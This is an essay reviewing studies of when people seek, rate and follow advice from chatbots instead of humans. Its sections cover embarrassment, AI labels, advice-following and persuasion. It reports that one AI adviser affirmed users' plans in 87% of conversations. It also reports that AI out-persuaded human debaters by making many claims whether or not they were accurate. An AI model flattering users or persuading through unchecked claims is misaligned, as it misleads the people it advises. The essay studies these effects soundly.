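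The numbers in this example are invented. A woman with a large credit card debt can pay to see a human adviser or use a free chatbot. A good repayment plan would save her £300. She thinks the adviser has an 80% chance of giving her one, which makes the advice worth £240 to her on average. She gives the chatbot a 45% chance, which makes its advice worth £135.

| | Adviser, debt from medical bills | Adviser, debt from frivolous spending | Chatbot, either cause |
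|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value of the answer | £240 | £240 | £135 |
| Value of contact | £20 | £20 | £0 |
| Price | −£60 | −£60 | £0 |
| Time | −£30 | −£30 | −£5 |
| Social cost | −£10 | −£70 | £0 |
| **Net value** | **£160** | **£100** | **£130** |

She sees the adviser if her debt came from medical bills but uses the chatbot if it came from clothes she never wore, even though she still thinks the adviser is much more likely to help. The only difference is her embarrassment about seeing the adviser, which rises from the equivalent of £10 to £70. Anything above £40 would have led her to choose the chatbot. Embarrassment matters most when the two sources are otherwise close in value. If the adviser's plan would save her £3,000 instead of £300, the same embarrassment would not change her choice.

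She could also see the adviser without mentioning the clothes. This would keep the social cost at £10, but the adviser might then spread out her repayments without addressing her spending. If her silence cut the chance of a good plan to 55%, the answer would be worth £165 and the visit £85, which is less than the chatbot would be worth. In *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI*, Zaino quotes So, Sussman and Yang's warning that the risk of judgment "can suppress the very disclosure" that makes advice useful. Social cost can therefore make a human's advice worse, as well as making people less willing to ask for it.

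Nobody actually does this calculation when deciding where to get help with a credit card bill. The model also treats the sources as alternatives, although many people consult several. It is mainly useful for showing which perceived differences between sources could change a decision, even when those perceptions are mistaken. For example, a person's decision depends on the social consequences she expects, which may be far worse than those she would actually face.

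### Do helpers mind as much as askers fear?

In 2008 research by Francis Flynn and Vanessa Bohns (then publishing as Vanessa Lake), participants guessed how many strangers they would need to ask for a favour before enough agreed, then went round a campus asking. The favours included lending a phone, filling in a questionnaire and walking with them towards the gym. According to Scientific American's *Asking Advice Makes a Good Impression*, the guesses were 50% too high, so someone who expected to ask 15 people to get 5 to agree would have needed to ask only 10.

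However, a stranger may hand over a phone simply because it is awkward to refuse. The askers were wrong about whether people would help, but they might still have been right that they were a nuisance. In *Surprisingly Happy to Have Helped* (2022), Zhao and Epley compared what askers expected with how helpers felt. Askers underestimated how willing helpers would be and how good helping would make them feel, and overestimated how inconvenienced helpers would feel.

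In later work cited by San Martin and colleagues, Bohns and Flynn found that potential helpers also underestimate how uncomfortable it is to ask for help. A manager who tells new staff to "just ask" may not understand why they don't ask.

The fear of looking stupid by asking for help can also be mistaken. Brooks, Gino and Schweitzer gave 199 students seven questions from an IQ test. Before starting, the students could ask for advice from a partner who had supposedly already answered the questions, send that partner a friendly greeting, or send nothing. Half the students would earn $1 for each correct answer, and 73.5% of them asked for advice. The other half would earn $1 for each point their partner gave them when rating their competence from 1 to 7, and only 32.7% of them asked.

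The difference probably overstates how much they feared looking incompetent. Good advice could directly raise the first group's pay but not the second's, so the payment scheme changed what they could gain from advice as well as the social risk of asking for it. Still, the second group had nothing to lose by asking unless they thought it would lower their rating.

In a second experiment, 170 students did a puzzle and then received a message from a partner who was supposedly about to try the same one. The partner was actually a computer program. Students who were asked for advice rated the partner as more competent, and were more inclined to seek the partner's advice themselves, than students who received only a friendly greeting. The researchers think this is because being asked is flattering. People value their own advice, so they think well of anyone who wants it.

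Asking for help doesn't always improve the asker's image. People thought less of an experimenter who asked them about subjects they had named as their own weak points. Asking about a very easy task didn't affect the asker's image. These results need independent replication more than most, because Harvard later found that Gino had committed research misconduct in other papers, a finding Gino disputes.

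Most of this evidence concerns a single request, often to a stranger. It doesn't show how a friend feels about the third call in a month, which is closer to what worried Leon, or what a debt adviser privately thinks of a client who has spent thousands on clothes. Participants in Shi and colleagues' study did find strangers less judgmental than they had feared, but the researchers had told those strangers to be supportive.

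People can misread a reaction even after they have asked. Coco, a 25-year-old teacher in Wan and Hwang's study, lost all her money to a scam while living away from home. When she told her parents, their response sounded like blame and made her feel worse. She also told an AI, which suggested that they were probably worried about her. She later explained to her parents how she had felt, found them understanding, and has since told them more about her life. Her parents already knew about the scam, so the change came from how she understood their reaction.

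Even a mistaken fear of asking has consequences. San Martin and colleagues' participants spent minutes stuck, and many of them showed visible signs of stress. Someone who dreads a call to her sister for a week still suffers during that time, even if her sister turns out to be kind.

### A chatbot called Sam

People sometimes disclose more when they believe they are talking to a person, so fear of judgment can't be the only thing that matters. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) reports an experiment in which 22 adults each talked to two identical chatbots that followed the same script. The researchers introduced one as "Chatbot D12" and the other as Sam, a human research assistant. Both asked about the participants' health, work, social lives and goals. Participants wrote longer answers to Sam, felt they had disclosed more and found the conversation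 more comforting.

Most participants suspected that Sam was a chatbot too. The researchers take this to mean that a human name and introduction are enough to make people respond more socially, even if they don't believe they're talking to a human. But because the experiment compared two suspected chatbots, it gives little evidence of how much people would tell someone they knew was a real person.

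This result may differ from So, Sussman and Yang's because of what people had to reveal. The questions were personal but fairly neutral, and most people can describe their career goals without shame. In the model, the social cost of telling Sam would be close to zero, so the value of contact could determine how much people said. Admitting to frivolous debts has a much higher social cost. An experiment that varied both the introduction and how embarrassing the questions were could test this explanation.

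Longer answers are also an imperfect measure of openness, since people may write more to Sam because a curt reply to a person seems rude. Participants' answers to D12 were shorter but expressed stronger emotions, both positive and negative, roughly as one would expect if they felt less need to make a good impression on a machine. They rated D12 slightly friendlier than Sam and trusted the two about equally. The study had only 22 participants, so all these differences need confirming in a larger sample.

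Shi and colleagues' participants, by contrast, wrote more to the AI than to strangers, perhaps because they were matching its longer messages. Matching can't explain why people wrote more to Sam than to D12, because both used the same script.

### What asking a chatbot can cost

Chatbots also have drawbacks, including for privacy. Most of Wan and Hwang's participants felt that AI protected their privacy, which made them freer to express themselves. They seem to have meant that it won't gossip. But a chatbot does produce a written record on a company's computers, and AI companies use software to analyse conversations, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's studies of their own users show. Someone may reasonably prefer to ask either a chatbot or her sister, depending on whether she worries more about gossip or a data leak.

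Worries about privacy can cancel the advantage of not being judged. Vereckey reports So as saying that AI loses its appeal if people worry that a human will eventually see what they have typed. In the invented example, if this worry reduced the chatbot's net value by £40, from £130 to £90, the woman with the frivolous debt would go back to the adviser, whose net value is £100. People are likely to worry most about the same secrets that they find hard to tell a human adviser. At work, their boss might read the record. Participants in San Martin and colleagues' study wanted any robot that watched for signs of trouble to work without recording them, and one said it should help but not track performance.

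Using a chatbot can also affect how a human adviser treats the user. *Using AI to verify human advice could damage your professional relationships* (Setionago, 2026) reports research suggesting that clients may strain their relationship with a professional by also consulting AI. Earlier studies had found that advisers sometimes react badly when clients consult other human experts. A client who double-checks her adviser's plan with a chatbot may therefore have a new reason to be embarrassed. The Belgian patients who had not told their therapists about their chatbots may have been avoiding this reaction, though they may also have overestimated it.

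## Do people rate AI advice lower when they know an AI wrote it?

People usually rate comforting messages and personal advice slightly lower when they believe an AI wrote them. But when they don't know the source, they tend to rate AI replies above human ones, so an honestly labelled AI reply can still be rated as highly as a human one, or higher. With numerical estimates, the AI label can even make people view the advice more favourably.

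### Aversion and appreciation

Psychologists studied how people react to machine advice well before chatbots, mostly using statistical forecasts. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people to act as a business school's admissions officer and use application data to predict how well real past students had done compared with their classmates. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw each student's true result, another watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts, a third did both, and a fourth had no practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

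The model was more accurate than people in all five studies by Dietvorst and colleagues. Yet participants who had watched it work were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform a human. The researchers compare them to a driver who forgives herself for choosing a bad route but stops trusting her GPS when it makes the same mistake.

By contrast, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people relied more on advice when they were told it came from an algorithm than when they were told it came from other people. They asked 202 people to guess someone's weight from a photograph, showed them advice of 163 pounds (the true weight was 164), and let them guess again. Some participants read that the advice came from an algorithm, and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true because the algorithm simply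 averaged those guesses. The weight of advice, which measures how far participants moved from their first guess toward the advice, was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for the people (d = 0.42). Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would therefore move to 152 on the algorithm's advice, but only to 149 on the same advice from people. Logg and colleagues found the same tendency when participants predicted the chart positions of songs and whom a stranger would find attractive. Other researchers who were asked to predict the result of the attraction experiment expected participants to rely more on the advice from people.

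The two papers are compatible. Logg and colleagues' participants never saw the algorithm make a mistake, while Dietvorst and colleagues studied how people respond after seeing an algorithm make one. As Logg and colleagues point out, people in the earlier experiments who had not seen the model perform chose it more often than they chose a human.

The studies also differed in what people could choose instead of the algorithm. Most of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants chose between the model and their own judgment, which people generally give too much weight. Logg and colleagues compared an algorithm with another outside adviser. When they instead let people choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, the preference for the algorithm weakened. National security professionals also gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

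A chatbot user may seldom get the kind of feedback that put people off the model. If she asks whether to forgive her sister, nobody will show her the correct answer. But if the chatbot gives her the wrong time for the last train and she misses it, she might forgive it less readily than she would a friend.

### Two decades of experiments, few of them with chatbots

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies summarised by MIT Sloan, found that people favoured AI only when they thought it more capable and saw no need for personal treatment, and then only slightly (d = 0.27). Otherwise, they favoured the human by a wider margin (d = 0.50). MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) says people tend to favour AI for tasks such as fraud detection and resist it for therapy. Much of what people would otherwise ask a friend is closer to therapy than to fraud detection.

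*Not all AI is created equal* (2025) pooled 440 comparisons involving 76,142 people and found a small average bias against AI (d = −0.21). But results vary so widely that a new study could be expected to find anything from a very large bias against AI (−1.20) to a large one in its favour (0.78), according to the detailed results published online as *Descriptive Statistics*. Some of this variation depends on who the AI is compared with, as people were biased against AI when the alternative was an expert (−0.27) but showed no preference when it was a non-expert (0.01).

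The average for AI assistants, the category closest to chatbots, was −0.22, almost the same as for plain algorithms. But the studies were published between 2002 and 2023, so few can have involved anything like today's chatbots.

### When the source is hidden

Researchers hide who wrote the replies to find out how good AI replies are on their own. *The Role of AI in Peer Support for Young People* (Young, Jawara and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 study that did this with GPT-3.5, which is now long outdated. The researchers showed 622 Americans aged 18 to 24 four messages asking for help, each with replies from a peer, an adult mentor, a therapist and ChatGPT. Participants preferred ChatGPT's replies to the messages about relationships, self-expression and physical health, but preferred the mentor's reply to the message about suicidal thoughts.

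That exception rests on very little text, since participants saw only one ChatGPT reply on each subject. The "mentor" was one of the researchers, who wrote with the help of a crisis line's training materials. Participants also imagined that a friend had sent them the message, so they were partly judging what they would send, which may differ from what they would want to receive.

In a study described in The Decoder's *ChatGPT gives better advice*, 404 people compared advice columnists' answers with those of ChatGPT (GPT-4), and about 70% to 85% favoured ChatGPT, depending on which quality they were judging. ChatGPT's answers were longer, but participants still preferred them, by a slightly smaller margin, when the researchers cut them to about the columnists' length. Even so, 77% of participants said they would rather have a human answer their own questions about social problems.

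Kumar and colleagues made the comparison harder for the AI by using the comments that Reddit users had voted the best. Their 161 "experts" were teachers, human resources staff, coaches, counsellors and others who give advice at work. For each post, the experts read four unlabelled replies: the top comment, another highly rated comment, and one reply each from GPT-4o and GPT-5. They ranked the AI replies above the human ones, by a wider margin when they considered the benefit over several months.

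After ranking the replies, participants picked out the ones they thought an AI had written. They flagged the AI replies far more often than the human comments, though they also wrongly flagged about one in five human comments. They evidently preferred the AI replies even though the prose was recognisably artificial. But they may not have thought about who wrote the replies until the researchers asked.

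In a follow-up, Kumar and colleagues had an AI revise the top Reddit comments, and a new group of 49 raters ranked the revised comments above the other edited replies for overall quality. Much of the AI's advantage therefore seems to come from things an editor can add, such as structure and thoroughness. Length may also matter, because the revised comments averaged 317 words, up from 113.

Shi and colleagues cite a recent meta-analysis that put AI's advantage in short empathic replies at d = 0.55, which means a randomly chosen AI reply would be rated higher than a randomly chosen human one about 65 times in 100. They caution that in most of the underlying studies, participants didn't know the source of the replies and couldn't choose it. All but one of the medical studies pooled in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (2026) also hid the source, and the judges were often stand-ins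 for patients, such as medical students. These studies compared only written text, so a doctor who is kind in person but curt in writing would do badly.

### Changing only the label

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of the label itself, with nine studies and 6,282 participants. Participants described an emotional situation, and an AI wrote a reply. The researchers randomly told some participants that a person had written it and others that an AI had. Participants then rated how empathic and supportive the reply was and how it made them feel.

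An AI wrote every reply and the labels were assigned at random, so the replies under the two labels were equally good on average. Any difference in ratings must therefore come from what participants believed about the writer. Because no person wrote any of the replies, the comparison does not test whether a person would have written a better one.

Participants found the replies more empathic and supportive, and felt more positive and fewer negative emotions, when they thought a person had written them. The result held for replies of different lengths, for different delays and for several AI models. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, gives the difference in the first study as d = 0.34. At that size, if you picked one participant from each group at random, the one who thought a person had written the reply would rate it higher about 60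 times in 100. The publisher's press release, carried in Scimex's *AI chatbots can be comforting, but only if we think they're human*, overstates this with the claim that people "tend to reject" an AI's support unless someone falsely labels it as human, since people can rate a reply somewhat lower and still find it comforting.

Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, varied both the real author and the label. Their texts were advice to a friend facing a break-up, half written by people and half by GPT-4. In their first experiment, 641 people rated some of these texts from 1 to 5 under a human label, an AI label or no label. The average ratings for overall quality under the two labels were:

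| Real author | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 3.64 | 3.52 |
| GPT-4 | 4.13 | 3.91 |

GPT-4's advice still scored higher than the human advice, 3.91 to 3.64, when both were labeled honestly. The label's effect was not statistically significant by the strict standard the researchers had set. But both the AI and the human advice got lower ratings on all four qualities measured when labeled as AI-written, which points more to a small effect than to none. The researchers had excluded 288 of the original 931 participants for failing to correctly recall what they had read about the author.

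In the second experiment, with 500 people, Festor and colleagues repeated the label on every page, next to a picture of a person or a robot. This time the AI label significantly lowered ratings of overall quality (d = 0.26) and of how much the author seemed to share the reader's feelings (d = 0.21). The AI's writing still raised quality ratings about twice as much as the label lowered them (d = 0.53).

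Ovsyannikova and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people felt more heard by AI replies than by human ones, but less heard when they believed an AI had replied. When the labels were accurate, these two effects cancelled out, and people felt about equally heard by both. However, in an experiment that Festor and colleagues cite, people found human-written stories more empathic than AI-written ones, whoever they thought the author was.

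### Better words from a source that matters less

The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* offers an explanation for each effect. The psychologist Mark Thornton compares AI empathy to averaging many people's guesses about the weight of a cow. A model trained on a vast number of human attempts at comfort produces replies that lack the clumsiness of most individual attempts. If so, the AI replies resemble the "algorithm" in Logg and colleagues' weight experiment, which also combined many people's efforts.

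People may rate advice lower when it is labeled as AI-written because a chatbot gives up nothing to write it. When a friend loses sleep to answer a long message at midnight, her reply is evidence that she cares. The same words from a chatbot don't provide that evidence, so they can mean less to the reader.

Two of Rubin and colleagues' results fit this account. Labelling a reply as human or AI mattered most when the reply emphasised shared feeling and care. "You seem torn between relief and guilt" can be a useful observation whoever makes it, but "my heart aches for you" is only worth something if the writer feels it. Participants also rated replies labelled as human lower when they suspected that AI had helped. This second result is weaker evidence because the researchers didn't assign the suspicion at random, and people may have suspected AI because they disliked the reply.

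Effort can't be the whole explanation, because Wenger and colleagues' participants knew which replies came from an AI and still thought it had put in more effort than the humans. They may have been judging how much care the text appeared to show rather than how much effort went into writing it. Some of the label effect could also come from a general dislike of AI. Festor and colleagues found that people with more favourable views of AI gave higher ratings, but to the texts overall, not just those labelled as AI.

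An honestly labelled AI reply should be rated higher than a human one when its advantage in wording is larger than the penalty for its source, so the result depends on who wrote the human reply. The advantage is large against a stranger's hurried paragraph and smaller against a skilled writer, as it was when Wenger and colleagues brought in crisis responders. The penalty may well be larger when the alternative is someone whose concern the reader values, though these experiments rarely include such a person.

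### Is the penalty shrinking?

There is some evidence that the bias against AI is shrinking. In the detailed results of *Descriptive Statistics*, the average bias fell from −0.42 in studies from 2015 to 2019 to −0.12 in those from 2020 onwards, where zero means no bias. Judgments of AI's competence and performance rose from −0.31 to 0.02, so people seem to have stopped doubting that AI can do the job. Emotional responses also improved, from −0.60 to −0.17, but remained negative.

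Familiarity is only one possible reason. AI also improved over those years, and researchers may have tested it on different tasks. The studies end in 2023, so they can't show how a few years of daily chatbot use have affected the way people rate AI advice.

Festor and colleagues found a weaker label effect than earlier studies did, and they suggest that people may have got used to AI-generated text. But they had finished collecting their data by the time the questionnaire used by Rubin and colleagues was published, so the two teams' participants may not have differed much in their experience of chatbots. A more likely reason is that Rubin and colleagues' participants read replies to their own troubles, while Festor and colleagues' participants judged advice meant for someone else. Festor and colleagues also picked the texts that seemed most human, which may have made the AI label less believable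 or less off-putting.

In Shi and colleagues' experiments, however, the share of people who chose to confide in an AI fell between March 2025 and spring 2026. To settle the question, researchers would have to repeat the same label experiment every year with similar participants.

### One message or ten years of them

Nearly all these ratings are of a single message or piece of advice, and an AI reply may be most appealing the first time. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) reports that people like the replies, which follow a template. Readers can't notice the template from one reply, but a user who gets the same acknowledgment, reassurance and gentle question every evening for a month probably will, and might start to find the replies hollow. The repetition might also be soothing, since people don't always want novelty from those who comfort them.

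Ratings of a single message also don't measure what sympathy does for a friendship. Desmond Ong, who co-wrote the review *AI-Generated Empathy*, told the Association for Psychological Science that when people comfort each other, they also build a relationship they can fall back on later. Ong also thinks people need the disagreement that comes with real relationships. A friend who says you were unfair to your sister might get a low score for support that evening but later turn out to be right.

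Suppose a man texts an old friend that his father has died, and the friend replies, "Oh no. I'm coming over." Strangers rating that message for empathy would probably prefer three warm paragraphs from a chatbot, and the man might too if he judged the two texts side by side. But those ratings wouldn't reflect that the friend is already on the way and remembers the man's father.

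## How far do people follow the advice a chatbot gives?

Most people say they follow a chatbot's personal advice, but it is harder to show that the advice changes what they do. In a British trial, three-quarters of those who had discussed a personal problem with a chatbot said weeks later that they had acted on its advice. When researchers watched people divide a lottery prize with a charity, neither a chatbot's advice nor a person's made a clear difference. AI has moved people's opinions and donations more when researchers instructed it to persuade them.

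### Weight of advice

Suppose a woman guesses that repairing her washing machine will cost £100. A chatbot tells her £160, and she sets aside £130. Her weight of advice is

(final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

which is (130 − 100) ÷ (160 − 100), or 0.5. She would score 0 if she stuck to £100 and 1 if she switched to £160.

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 sets of data on 17,296 people, collected before ChatGPT existed. People moved their estimates 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested it would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested the advice would be good. If two estimates are independent and equally good, moving halfway usually gives the most accurate answer, so people tend to rely too much on their own first guess.

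An average weight of advice can hide how people use advice. Someone who ignores it 70% of the time and adopts it completely the other 30% averages 0.3 without ever compromising, as Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024) point out in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*. In their experiment, 89 people repeatedly estimated how much of a display was blue or orange, saw a machine's recommendation and answered again. Most did compromise, but some trusted recommendations more when they were far from their first estimate, and others trusted them less.

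The measure also fails when the adviser agrees with the user. If the chatbot had also said £100, the formula would divide by zero, even though the agreement might have made the woman more confident. Nor does the measure work for many personal decisions, such as whether to leave a husband, because the options aren't numbers. Researchers who study such decisions usually ask people afterwards whether they followed the advice, or have them mark their opinion on a scale before and after receiving it.

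### Three-quarters said they followed it

For *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 adults broadly representative of the UK. Most chose a problem with their health, career or relationships and discussed it with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned about one in nine to talk to it about a hobby instead. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants reported whether they had followed the advice.

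Of the people who had discussed a personal problem with a chatbot, 75.6% said they had followed its advice, but so did 59.5% of those who had talked about a hobby. A keen cook might have tried a suggested recipe anyway, and some people with personal problems would probably also have done what the chatbot advised without asking it.

People followed advice on serious matters nearly as often as on trivial ones. The researchers combined participants' ratings of how severe their problem was with ratings by software. People with moderately severe problems were the most likely to follow the advice, but 62% of those with very severe problems also said they did. Software also rated the advice itself on how much was at stake, how hard it would be to undo and how long it would take. More than 60% of people followed advice in the high-stakes categories, and the researchers found no clear relationship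 between the stakes and whether people followed the advice. However, most participants raised fairly low-stakes issues.

Participants who discussed health were more likely to follow advice than those who discussed careers (73.0% against 64.8%). Career advice may take longer than three weeks to act on. Younger people, religious believers, experienced chatbot users and people who found the chatbot's advice surprising were also more likely to follow it.

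The researchers also found that giving the chatbot participants' personal details and questionnaire answers raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Telling it to be more specific or to put more emphasis on safety made no reliable difference. Personalisation could matter more in ordinary use, because a chatbot that someone has used for months may have far more information about them. But familiarity may matter more than personalisation. In their five-day trial, Akbulut and colleagues found that repeated use had a larger effect than personalisation on how competent and useful people thought the AI was.

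All the figures on following advice are self-reported. People may misremember what they did, or say yes because they think the researchers want them to. "Following" is also vague, since a man advised to apologise to his brother, drink less and see a doctor might reasonably say yes after doing only one of these.

### Why they felt no better

Luettgau and colleagues combined several questionnaires into a single well-being score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than people who had discussed a hobby, perhaps because thinking about a problem is less pleasant. By the follow-up, the difference had disappeared and both groups were roughly back where they had started. About 6% to 8% of participants got noticeably worse on short tests for depression or anxiety, with very similar rates whichever topic they had discussed.

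People who followed the advice improved by 0.11 more on the well-being score than people who didn't. For hobby advice, the difference was larger, at 0.17. Following a hobby tip is unlikely to help someone more than resolving problems in a marriage, so the advice itself may not have caused the difference. People who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

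The comparison between the groups could also have missed a real benefit. Only about 16 more people in every 100 followed advice after discussing a problem than after discussing a hobby. Even if following personal advice caused the entire 0.11 improvement, those additional people would raise the problem group's average by less than 0.02, which is too small for the trial to detect reliably. The trial also had no group that talked to a friend or to nobody, so it can't show whether the chatbot was better than either.

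### Dividing a £97 prize

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, observed people making a decision instead of asking about it afterwards. Some of the 572 participants acted as advisers. The others entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. The researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision. They randomly assigned the people entering the lottery to talk to ChatGPT-5.5, talk to another participant or get no advice before they decided.

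| | AI adviser | Human adviser | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness, rated from 1 to 7 | 5.64 | 4.35 | |
| Words the adviser wrote | 525 | 65 | |
| Affirmed what the person planned or did | 87% | 47% | |
| Suggested an amount to give | 64% | 33% | |
| Average amount suggested | £36.7 | £35.9 | |
| **Average donation** | **£25.8** | **£28.3** | **£30.4** |

Participants trusted the AI much more (d = 0.92). They also found its advice more convincing and of higher quality, and said it had changed their minds slightly more. But the differences in donations were not statistically significant.

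The advice may still have had an effect, since the results are compatible with the AI having reduced the average donation by about £10 or raised it by about £1, compared with no advice. Advice can also change individual donations without changing the average, for example if a chatbot persuades one person to give £15 more and another to give £15 less.

The human advisers were ordinary participants with no particular interest in charity, and some gave only short, low-effort answers. Although the researchers had promised not to deceive anyone, only 64% of those with a human adviser believed they were talking to a human. When the researchers looked only at people who believed it, the donation results were the same, but those people no longer reported that the human had changed their minds less than the AI did.

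Maier and colleagues suggest that donations were similar because the AI and the human advisers recommended similar amounts. The human advisers came from the same group as the people they advised, so it makes sense that they had similar ideas about what to give. The AI seems to have adapted to the user. When the researchers asked it the same question without a conversation, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation with a person, it suggested £36.7 on average.

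This could explain why the two kinds of adviser had similar effects. It doesn't explain why people who got advice from either kind gave no more than people who got none, even though both kinds suggested more than people typically gave. Either people mostly ignored the suggestions, or the advisers tended to suggest large amounts to people who already planned to be generous.

### Selling a laptop to your uncle

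Moral advice can change people's opinions even when they have reason to distrust its source. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) gave people everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds an online buyer who will pay $300. Participants marked what the person should do on a 100-point scale from selfish to altruistic.

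In the first experiment, 189 people read advice that argued for either a selfish or an altruistic answer. GPT-4o wrote all of it, but the researchers told some participants that it came from a philosopher called Frederick Shields. People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 to 15 points more selfish than people who read altruistic advice. Participants considered the philosopher more reliable than the AI, but the two were about equally persuasive.

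In the second experiment, 490 people first asked a chatbot called AdviceAI their own questions. The researchers had set it up to give half of them useless answers. When one participant asked how to deal with teammates who weren't doing their share, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. Everyone then read sensible advice about a dilemma, supposedly from the same chatbot. People who had seen the useless answers said they trusted it less and were less willing to follow its advice. Yet their opinions moved just as much as those of people who had seen good answers.

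The third experiment, with 663 people, varied how the chatbot justified a selfish recommendation. A recommendation with only a restatement of the dilemma moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option, and giving sensible reasons instead worked no better. But when the chatbot argued that laptops might become sentient and feel underappreciated at the lower price, people moved about 7 points the other way. The researchers had not predicted this reversal, so it needs confirming.

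*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports a similar result. When people faced a dilemma about sacrificing one life to save five, adding an argument to the advice made it no more persuasive. Landes and colleagues think people check whether advice seems good enough and, if it does, defer to it without weighing the reasons.

In both Landes's and Maier's experiments, people trusted one source more without being influenced more by it. Landes's participants trusted the human more, but the AI persuaded them equally well. Maier's participants gave about the same amount to charity in either case, even though they trusted the AI more. A company whose customers trust its chatbot more than its staff therefore can't assume they are more likely to do what the chatbot suggests.

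### AI against debaters and fundraisers

People who argue for a living are a harder test for AI than the advisers in Maier's experiment. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a British policy by text with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them. The researchers measured how much people's agreement with the policy changed on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

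Members of the public raised agreement by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, elite competitive debaters by 8.3 and AI systems by about 13. The debaters had helped choose the topics, spent an average of eight hours on paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Coaching them with a tool that showed what the AI would have said narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted how persuasive someone was, whether or not the claims were accurate.

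In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Talking to one of them increased the average donation by about 7 pence, compared with about 21 pence for talking to the AI.

Most of these effects faded. Among people surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When the donors got another £1 about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

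Participants didn't know whether they were talking to an AI, and the humans were all strangers. A friend who knows what matters to someone might do better than an AI or a stranger, even if the friend writes slowly.

### Advising and persuading

In both donation experiments, people talked to an AI before deciding how much to give to charity. Only Hackenburg's AI clearly raised donations, most likely because the researchers had told it to. Maier's AI had instructions only to advise on the decision, and it usually affirmed what the user had in mind, which gave the user no new reason to donate more.

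Other results fit this explanation. Landes's advice, which argued for one side, changed people's answers. Maier and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which advice encouraging dishonesty made people more dishonest, whether it came from a human or an AI. But they cite another study in which human advice made people more generous in economic games than AI advice did, so the source can matter too.

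Other differences between the donation experiments might account for some of the gap. Hackenburg's participants were giving away pennies they already had, while Maier's were deciding about £97 they would probably never win. The experiments also used different AI models, and only Maier's participants knew when they were talking to an AI.

Maier's participants may also have largely made up their minds before they got advice. Those who received it had already written down how much they planned to give, and that amount accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in what they finally gave. Writing the amount down could itself have made them reluctant to change it.

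In the policy conversations, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people who had agreed less with the policy at the start and 3.7 points among those who had agreed more. This difference is partly because people who already agree strongly can't move much further. The AI's lead was also somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue. Still, 48% of those who began by opposing a policy supported it after talking to the AI. People may be harder to persuade when they have thought a decision through than when they merely lean one way, but none of these experiments measured that directly.

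### Following advice without being influenced by it

People who had already decided what to do, and whose chatbot agreed, would truthfully tell Luettgau and colleagues that they had followed its advice. An experiment comparing them with people who had asked nobody would find that the advice had no effect on what they did.

Many people who follow a chatbot's advice may have already planned to do what it suggested, because chatbots so often affirm people's plans. The share of people whose behaviour changed because of the advice is therefore probably well below 75.6%.

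Changing someone's opinion is also different from changing what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), an earlier paper involving several of Hackenburg's team, reports experiments with 14,779 people. Conversations with AI increased the share who signed real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. But the researchers found no sign that the conversations that changed attitudes most also changed behaviour most. Giving people information helped change their attitudes, but the researchers found no evidence that it made them more likely to act.

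This is a reason for caution about Landes's results, which are all opinions about what someone else should do. A person whose opinion moves 7 points towards selling the laptop online might still sell her own laptop to her uncle, because she will see him at family gatherings.

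## Do people know when to trust a chatbot?

People only partly know when to trust a chatbot. On average, they trust its right answers more than its wrong ones, and they catch crude mistakes fairly well, but they miss many plausible ones. They also tend to trust answers that are long or that agree with them, whether or not they're correct. Several remedies that researchers have tried change how much people trust chatbots in general but don't help them spot the mistakes.

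### Following more advice and scoring lower

There are two ways to rely on advice appropriately and two ways to fail.

| | The person follows the advice | The person sets it aside |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **The AI is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Someone who "follows" correct advice may have had the same answer in mind already. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore had people answer once before seeing the advice and once after. They ignored the cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, and calculated two rates from the rest:

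relative AI reliance = switches to correct advice ÷ cases where the person was first wrong and the AI was right

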